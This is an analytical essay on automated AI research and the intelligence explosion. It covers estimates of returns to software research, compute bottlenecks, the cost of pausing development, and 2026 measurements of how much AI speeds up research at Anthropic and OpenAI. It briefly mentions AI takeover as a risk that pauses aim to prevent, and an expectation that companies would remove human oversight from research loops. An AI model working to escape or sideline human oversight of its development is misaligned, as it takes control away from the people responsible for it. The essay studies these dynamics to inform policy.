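In Forethought's equations, software progress on fixed hardware slows down if r = 0.7. It no longer slows down if each doubling of software brings at least 16% more computing power, and the new chips are used both for experiments and for running more AI researchers. Nobody could build chips that fast if software doubled every 11 days. At the old pace of one doubling every three months, however, computing power would have to grow by about 80% a year.

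Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% of the work automated in other sectors, growth reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as task automation advanced fast enough. As in the 335-day example, a singularity is the point at which the calculated growth path becomes infinite, so the result is better read as a sign of strong acceleration than as a forecast for a particular year.

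### A month's pause at three moments

*Before automation.* Nothing in the models implies that a month's pause forgoes more than a month of progress at the old pace by the time it ends. But the pause also postpones automation, so the loss grows later. In Forethought's equations, the speed of research depends only on how good software already is, not on the date, so stopping for a month moves the entire later path back by a month. If two companies each pause for a month, one long before automation and the other just after it, both are a month behind schedule a year later.

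A developer loses less from the early pause when the supply of chips is growing, as in Gan's scenario. The model by Davidson and colleagues suggests that the loss is smaller still when only one AI company stops, because research in other sectors can continue and provide that company with better chips.

*During partial automation.* If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, a one-month pause at Anthropic in November 2026 would have lost at least 1.7 months of progress at the old pace. Lifland and colleagues stress that this acceleration requires much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under Forethought's median values, if AI speeds up only software research, which accounts for half of all progress, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. That would take about 19 times as much parallel labour, or researchers who think almost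 six times as fast.

The cost of a pause can rise substantially before AI replaces all human researchers. In a variant of Forethought's model, AI's boost to software progress grows steadily over five years, from 10% to the full speed-up. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year rises to 32%, though that variant also uses a higher r and a more distant ceiling. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and does not include full automation of coding or superhuman taste. Most of its simulations still show research output rising between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. The paper dates from February, before the acceleration that surprised the AI Futures Project.

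A slowdown at this stage can postpone the period of fastest progress. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to negotiate something more lasting.

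At Forethought's median, a month's pause immediately after full automation forgoes about four months of progress at the old pace, because software, which accounted for half of progress, now advances eight times as fast. Across the initial speed-ups considered, the loss ranges from 1 to 16 months. At the median, the loss from a month's pause rises to a little over five months near the peak and falls to under three by the end of the first year.

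If software has a ceiling, part of the loss is temporary. A company that pauses at the start is four old-pace months behind its original schedule when it resumes. By the end of the year it is fewer than three such months behind, because the original path has begun to flatten. If r starts at 2.4, the shortfall first grows very large. A company that pauses for a month reaches the peak a month late, but both paths end at the same ceiling.

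The AI Futures model has the same split between a takeoff that lasts months and one that stalls for lack of chips. In the stalled case, a pause costs little if chips keep arriving during the pause, since the company would have spent much of that time waiting for them anyway. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, a stall in software may be temporary, and the cost of a pause could start to rise again over years, rather than weeks, as automation spreads to other sectors.

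### One loop is not a race

None of these models includes a rival developer. Forethought simulates one company, the AI Futures Project simulates the leading one, and the model by Davidson and colleagues describes sectors of an economy. If a leader and its follower both progress according to Forethought's equations with the same inputs, the lead in calendar time stays the same, however high r is.

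To show that the leader pulls away, a model needs two developers with different inputs and a rate at which ideas leak between them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, identifies computing power as a difference that could matter, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and automation lets developers use it to run AI researchers. In Forethought's equations, nine times the computing power makes software progress about 3.7 times as fast at the same level of software, provided that the computing power also runs the AI researchers.

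The formula for unequal speeds implies that a month's pause would then leave the leader's calendar lead 3.7 months shorter than if it had carried on. Only one of those months would come out of its existing lead, and the other 2.7 are lead it would have gained by continuing. Parrack concludes that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down.

The nine-to-one ratio compares countries, and several companies split the larger, American share. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. A single American company facing a pooled Chinese project would have a much smaller advantage in computing power, or none.

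## Estimating the strength of the loop

In Forethought's equations, the cost of a month's pause keeps rising after full automation only if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Nobody can observe r for automated research yet, so researchers estimate it from the years when people did the work. Most central estimates are a little above 1. But AI companies were also buying far more chips in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress would have happened without the extra chips.

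### Two growth rates

The method compares how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. In the law of motion, the growth rate of software S is proportional to R^λ × S^(−β), where R is research effort. If software improved at a steady rate while effort grew, the growth of R^λ must have exactly offset the growth of S^β. It follows that

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

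If efficiency and effort both triple in a year, r is 1. If efficiency rises ninefold while effort triples, r is 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two such AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and r is about 0.6. If each needs 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and r is about 1.7.

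Past research effort included computing power for experiments as well as staff. A company that automates its research but buys no more chips gains only labour, so the r that applies to it may be much lower. Forethought's later simulation allowed for this by giving labour half the weight in research, which halved λ ÷ β at its median settings from 2.4 to 1.2. The historical estimates below do not include this reduction unless stated.

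### Estimates since 2024

In 2024 Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, which would mean that automated research slows down. Forethought considers chess less relevant to today's AI than image recognition. The research group Epoch AI found that image-recognition algorithms doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 1.1 for linear programming to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

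Eth and Davidson thought such figures were too low for AI as a whole because the figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and abilities that earlier models lacked altogether. They allowed up to a doubling for each omission and put r at 1 to 4. They then cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a company with fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgements, and they affect the final range more than the measurements do.

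Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill used published papers to measure research effort in image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages the central estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software after full automation would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that neither compute nor data limits progress.

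The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), uses a different kind of efficiency, the amount of useful work a trained model does per unit of computing power, because this determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Tadepalli pools four sources to estimate that this efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, and compares that with staff growth of about 2.4-fold to get an r of 1.07.

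Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count computing power as part of research effort. They assume that effort and efficiency have both tripled each year, which gives an r of 1. They call this calibration very rough, partly because companies do not publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems.

| Source | Software studied | Central r | Range |
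|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Forethought | AI software as a whole | none given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

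Only the statistical range for language models lies entirely above 1, and it relies on a doubtful measure of effort. Language models use ideas from other fields, so papers on language alone miss some of the relevant work. The true r is higher than the estimate if work in those other fields grew more slowly than work on language, and lower if it grew faster.

The growth of software efficiency is even less certain. Estimates from Tadepalli's four sources range from a 9% gain per year to a more than threefold gain per year. Using only the lowest estimate would make r about 0.1, and using only the highest would make it about 1.4. The lowest comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training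 run produced all of it except a factor of about 2.6.

If that pattern continues, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of improvements it could use. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the more hopeful explanation that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected larger runs. With fixed chips, researchers would look for other methods, but nobody knows how many exist.

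### Nine hundred times the labour on the same chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the limit this places on research speed is called the compute bottleneck. Its severity depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ), which is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, adding more of either one helps little without more of the other.

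A standard formula combines the two inputs:

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here L and C are labour and compute relative to their levels before automation, and both start with equal weight. Suppose automation raises labour 900-fold, as in Forethought's definition, while compute stays at 1. The last column applies Forethought's median penalty for parallel work, λ = 0.6.

| Elasticity | Increase in research input | Increase in research speed |
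|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.8 | 8.2-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold | 7.7-fold |
| 2 | 240-fold | 27-fold |
| 2.6 | 300-fold | 31-fold |

At an elasticity of 1, Forethought's own figure is 15-fold instead of 7.7-fold, because Forethought does not apply the penalty to the part of the increase that comes from faster thinking.

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite labour would only double research input. Once research input stops growing, progress slows because new improvements keep getting harder to find. A company can then no longer use the usual test, whether r is above 1, to predict whether its research will accelerate.

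At an elasticity of exactly 1, more labour always helps, but r shrinks in proportion to labour's weight. If companies spend efficiently, that weight equals labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, which leaves a third for labour and divides r by three. Their central estimates of r then fall from about 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. In the example from Chan and colleagues, each doubling would take about 46% longer than the one before, instead of 24% less time.

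If the elasticity is well above 1, abundant labour eventually dominates, and the full r applies.

### The same companies, opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They examined how the ratio of research compute to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as chips became cheaper relative to wages, using data from various years between 2014 and 2024.

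If compute means raw computing power, the estimated elasticity is about 2.6. Chips became cheaper, and the companies bought so many that compute's share of their research spending rose. That share would have fallen if they had badly needed more people to make use of each chip.

But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the company's best model. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second regression that measured compute by the number of such experiments a company could run. Frontier models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so each experiment cost more, yet the companies kept shifting their spending towards compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, 900 times the labour would not speed up research at all.

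Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version, because accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the answer if raw computing power were the right measure. But the second version has weaker data. They knew only how OpenAI had divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. The near-zero result is therefore a reason to take the bottleneck seriously, but a poor basis for a numerical estimate.

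### Weak links

Economists have a more general reason to expect bottlenecks, which they call weak links. As in Amdahl's law, the tasks that stay slow limit the whole. Charles Jones makes this argument about the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Large gains come only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

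*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds support for this in American economic history. Machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so each newly automated task brings a lasting gain. These gains arrive gradually, as machines take over more tasks.

Another economist, Benjamin Jones, puts numbers on the argument for research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He assumes that machines account for a third of research spending and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. It would go 4 times as fast if they also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do, 9 times as fast if they took over half, and 225 times as fast if they took over nine tenths.

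These figures suggest that a month's pause would set a company back fairly little through much of automation, but much more near the end. The elasticity of 0.5 is the median from earlier work on hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That work studied how people on a team complement each other, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers and chips. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but AI research depends much more on experiments.

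In the model Tadepalli uses, progress keeps accelerating only if AI quickly automates the remaining human tasks and becomes cheap enough to supply a growing workforce. Tadepalli estimates the speed of this automation from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At the central estimate, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Automation is more than three times as fast as the model requires, even after Tadepalli excludes the part due to larger training runs.

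Cheapness is the harder condition to meet in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, and both conditions hold in 49%. This suggests that tasks done by humans would slow the loop only temporarily. But the model leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot show whether that would become the next bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with an index that Epoch AI builds from benchmark results. One point on the index separates Claude Opus 4.7 from its successor, Opus 4.8. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI over a period in which the company's models improved by about 16 points, or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also expect the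 gain per point to be rising. The calculation predates the 1.7-fold acceleration that the AI Futures Project attributed to AI in the autumn.

### Smaller experiments and better choices

Eth and Davidson reply that automated researchers could make more progress with the same chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method let a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3, for example, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also extrapolate from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With abundant labour, a company could check every experiment for bugs, choose the most informative ones and stop each as soon as the result is clear. It could also concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as improving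 prompts and tools.

This reply is strongest if useful experiments can stay the same size while software improves. Each doubling of efficiency would then double both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers. Because the two inputs would grow together, the elasticity would not matter and the full historical r would apply.

If experiments have to keep pace with the best models, efficiency gains don't let the company run more of them. The company uses the same gains to train a more capable model, and a realistic test of that model takes as much computing power as before. Extrapolating from runs a thousandth of the size allows a thousand times as many experiments, but this gain happens only once. To keep research accelerating, the company would have to keep getting better at extrapolating or at choosing experiments, which is the improvement in research taste that the AI Futures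 Model relies on.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and want more data. Extrapolation from very small scales already works, but experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works in ever larger models.

### Experiments that could settle it

More analysis of past data is unlikely to settle how strong the loop is, because staff, chips and software all grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Past data also cannot show what happens when research labour rises a thousandfold. Economists developed the underlying growth model for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year. Taken literally, the model implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly, though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

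Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments on AI research itself. A company could randomly assign teams different compute budgets and compare what they discover. It could also test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. Only a few companies have enough chips for tests at the largest scale.

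Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well as compute, and using AI labour to keep the cost down. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be easy to run but would reveal little about the elasticity. In the formula above, doubling labour alone raises research input by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 46% at 2, and no manager could reliably tell these apart. At the same elasticities, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply research input by 2, 10 and 30. An experiment that gave some teams a hundred times as much AI labour would be far more informative, and companies may soon be able to afford one.

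### When later months cost more

The table below combines r with the elasticity to estimate the software progress lost in a one-month pause, measured in months of progress at the old pace. It assumes that research would have continued at the speed it had reached when the pause began. The first column of results covers a pause just after full automation, and the others cover a pause ten doublings of software later. As before, labour jumps 900-fold and then grows with software, λ is 0.6, and the two inputs start with equal weight. The number of useful experiments stays fixed, so the table leaves out the gains that Eth and Davidson expect. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Forethought assumes, the loss in overall AI progress is half of each figure.

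A month's pause forgoes more software progress later than in the first month only where the later figure exceeds the one in the first column of results. This never happens with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 1, it requires an r above 2, or above 3 if labour has only a third of the weight. With an elasticity of 2, an r slightly above 1 is enough. The loss can still be large even where it falls over time. For example, with an elasticity of 2 and an r of 0.8, a month's pause ten doublings after automation forgoes nine months of software progress.

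| Elasticity | Just after automation | Later, r = 0.8 | Later, r = 1.2 | Later, r = 1.9 | Later, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 months | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7 months | 0.3 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 2 | 27 months | 9 | 52 | 185 | 580 |

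## Measuring how much AI speeds up research today

Those losses depend on a degree of automation that no company has reached. A developer that pauses now gives up progress at its present speed, and researchers can try to measure how much of that speed comes from AI.

Nobody can observe the research speed multiplier directly, because no company runs a second copy of itself with the same chips and staff but no AI. Counts of code and agent hours are the least direct evidence, since they measure only how much AI a company uses. Tests of models' abilities are somewhat more direct, and studies of how much faster people work are more direct still. The most direct evidence comes from checking whether a company's models are improving faster than before, then estimating how much of the change AI caused.

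### How much AI the companies use

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the 80% may be too low, because its records miss some of Claude's work. It calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

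Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of the errors unfixed, so the estimate does not mean that it gained four years.

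OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the mid-August figure to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once. Agent hours cannot simply be added to human hours, because an agent may finish a person's afternoon of work in ten minutes or run all night and produce nothing useful.

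In the same data, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the company's public prices, while a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI had far more computing power by then, and some of the increase would have happened without agents. The company expects its overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures do.

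### What the models can do

METR measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a time horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

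An AI with a long time horizon saves less work than the horizon suggests. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon falls to 3.1 hours. Someone who gives it a longer job has to check whether it failed, and the horizon doesn't include the time spent checking.

OpenAI looked at the tasks its researchers gave to agents in their work. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI still considers its goal of an "automated research intern" by September met, though Fortune (2026) notes that the company judged this by its own metrics. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system can save a lot of labour but still take up a supervisor's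 attention.

Measured speed-ups also depend on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. Anthropic gives each new model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-times result as a real-world training speed-up, since a model can gain more when the starting code is inefficient.

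METR has run a similar test on code that had much less room for improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR had six models start from a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000, and that they made only small contributions. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain and had spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Experts have already spent years working on a frontier developer's main training code, so it probably resembles the speedrun code more than the code in Anthropic's exercise.

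Research also requires judgement about what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

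Suppose every research decision resembled one of these two sets. A model with those scores would then choose as well as the researchers overall only if the researchers went astray at about two thirds of their decisions. The test is better evidence that Claude can help a researcher who is stuck than that it could direct the project.

Models may do better when an experiment can settle the question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Models' ability to choose which questions deserve an experiment is harder to test, and OpenAI reports that high-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write.

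### How much faster people work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the question's exact meaning.

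METR (2026) judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's own 2025 trial, described by the programmer Simon Willison, also gave evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it was making them faster.

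That trial used AI tools from early 2025. METR began a larger one in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up across the sample and 25% for the developer who gained most.

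METR considers its newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time for eight of them by 4% and for the other two to one hour each. If the developer leaves those two out, the measured saving is 4%, but the true saving is 21%. Time was also hard to record for people who ran several agents at once, as many OpenAI researchers now do.

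The trials show that staff can sincerely report a speedup when they have slowed down, which is a good reason not to take the fourfold estimate at face value. They do not refute the estimate, because it concerns different people and a much stronger model.

### From faster people to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for output per person would not give the multiplier. Imagine a research project that takes 100 days, and suppose AI makes 80 days of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days. It runs 3.6 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share p of the original time by a factor s, Amdahl's law gives

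speed of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If AI does 80 days of a 100-day project fifty times as fast, instead of ten, the overall speed-up rises only to 4.6 times. It can't exceed 5 times, however fast AI does those 80 days. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 90 of the 100 days helps more, making the project 5.3 times as fast overall. If people have to spend 10 extra days checking the AI's work in the original example, the project takes 38 days and the overall speed-up falls to 2.6 times.

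Anthropic argues that the slow part of the work, setting the direction, may be only a single-digit percentage of the total, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. By Amdahl's law, a share that small would allow projects to run more than ten times as fast. The company would probably run short of chips for experiments before reaching that speed. It reports that its staff already produce far more new ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue.

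A company's total progress therefore rises by less than its employees' output. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI lets each person do the work of four and the computing power for research stays the same, software improves 2.1 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Forethought assumes, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, overall progress runs about 1.6 times as fast. If staff overestimated their gain and AI only doubled their labour, overall progress runs 1.2 times as fast.

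An eightfold rise in code is compatible with progress that is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain. Under Forethought's lower weight for extra parallel labour, even the fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by about a quarter.

Interviews with researchers offer a rough check on this conversion. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the views of five current or former employees of leading AI companies on a scenario in which research labour rose 900-fold while computing power grew as usual. They thought overall progress might go 2 to 20 times as fast, and most saw the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. If each doubling of labour multiplied the speed of progress by the same factor, a fourfold gain would make progress 1.15 to 1.8 times as fast. The interviewees came from the interviewers' professional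 networks and answered in March 2024, so this is mostly a check that the other figures are not absurd.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI would first speed up researchers who still had to oversee everything, then take over parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone. The 2026 data from OpenAI and Anthropic fit the middle stage best. The interviewees disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. One interviewee expected the companies to try to remove people from the process once people became the bottleneck.

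### Whether the models are improving faster

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve, instead of studying individual researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with access that no outside group had described before. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks holding some fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

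The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores for successive models had risen along a nearly straight line, so a steeper line means faster progress. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's calculation from the spring that the index rose by 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards, or 1.86 times as fast. METR included later models and estimated a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

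That interval covers only statistical error. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Outsiders could not have reached the estimate from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the public models, but says the unreleased ones rule this out. He also recalls how quickly expectations moved. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave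 a figure of at least 1.5.

The estimate also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models by trial and error. Progress on other abilities may not have sped up as much. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, which is broader than what METR measured.

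Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Tadepalli objects that the chips used for experiments matter too. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, which also speeds up progress. After accounting for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%.

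The equation above illustrates the objection. When labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the combined effect and compute 45%. If both together account for 80% of the acceleration, AI labour alone accounts for about 44%. The effect of the extra chips does not belong in the multiplier, even if AI caused the company to buy them, because the multiplier compares research with and without AI at equal inputs.

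Readers cannot settle this from METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own estimate was similar to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private report had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's and Anthropic's estimates draw on much of the same internal data, so their agreement adds less confidence than an independent measurement would.

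The difference between "almost 2" and "about 2" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold. But a measurement that could be 1.3 or 3 cannot show whether a company is above or below 2.

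### The multiplier in late 2026

The table converts METR's figures for total acceleration into a multiplier under each of the two views of AI's share. It applies that share only to the extra speed, so if AI causes 80% of a doubling in speed, the multiplier is 1.8.

| Total acceleration at Anthropic | Multiplier if AI causes 80% | Multiplier if AI causes 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, METR's low figure | 1.2 | 1.1 |
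| 1.4, with all developers' models | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2, METR's main estimate | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3, METR's high figure | 2.6 | 1.9 |

A defensible range for Anthropic's speedup in autumn 2026 is about 1.2 to 2.5, most likely 1.4 to 1.8. Estimates based on staff output are in the lower part of that range, at 1.2 to 1.6. The true figure could be slightly higher than the table implies, because AI was already helping with research during METR's comparison period. The evidence is fairly good for well-specified work but weaker for AI progress as a whole. No other developer has published a comparable measurement, and OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays cannot be used as one.

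The dispute over AI's share of the speedup matters less for estimating the effect of a pause today than for later pauses. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, stopping for a month loses about two months of progress at the old pace, whether the extra speed comes from AI or from chips. But the part due to AI may grow as models improve, while a company can keep adding chips during a pause and recover some of the loss afterwards.

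Chan and colleagues propose metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several would narrow the range directly.

| Proposed metric | What it would add |
|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | The share of work that AI has not sped up, for Amdahl's law |
| How a company divides its computing power | How much of the acceleration comes from more experiments |
| Researcher headcount, and the share of research spending that goes to capital | Whether AI and chips are replacing human labour |
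| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Time saved on the same task |
| Staff surveys | Perceived gains, and differences between safety and other teams |
| AI performance on research tasks | Which work AI could take over next |
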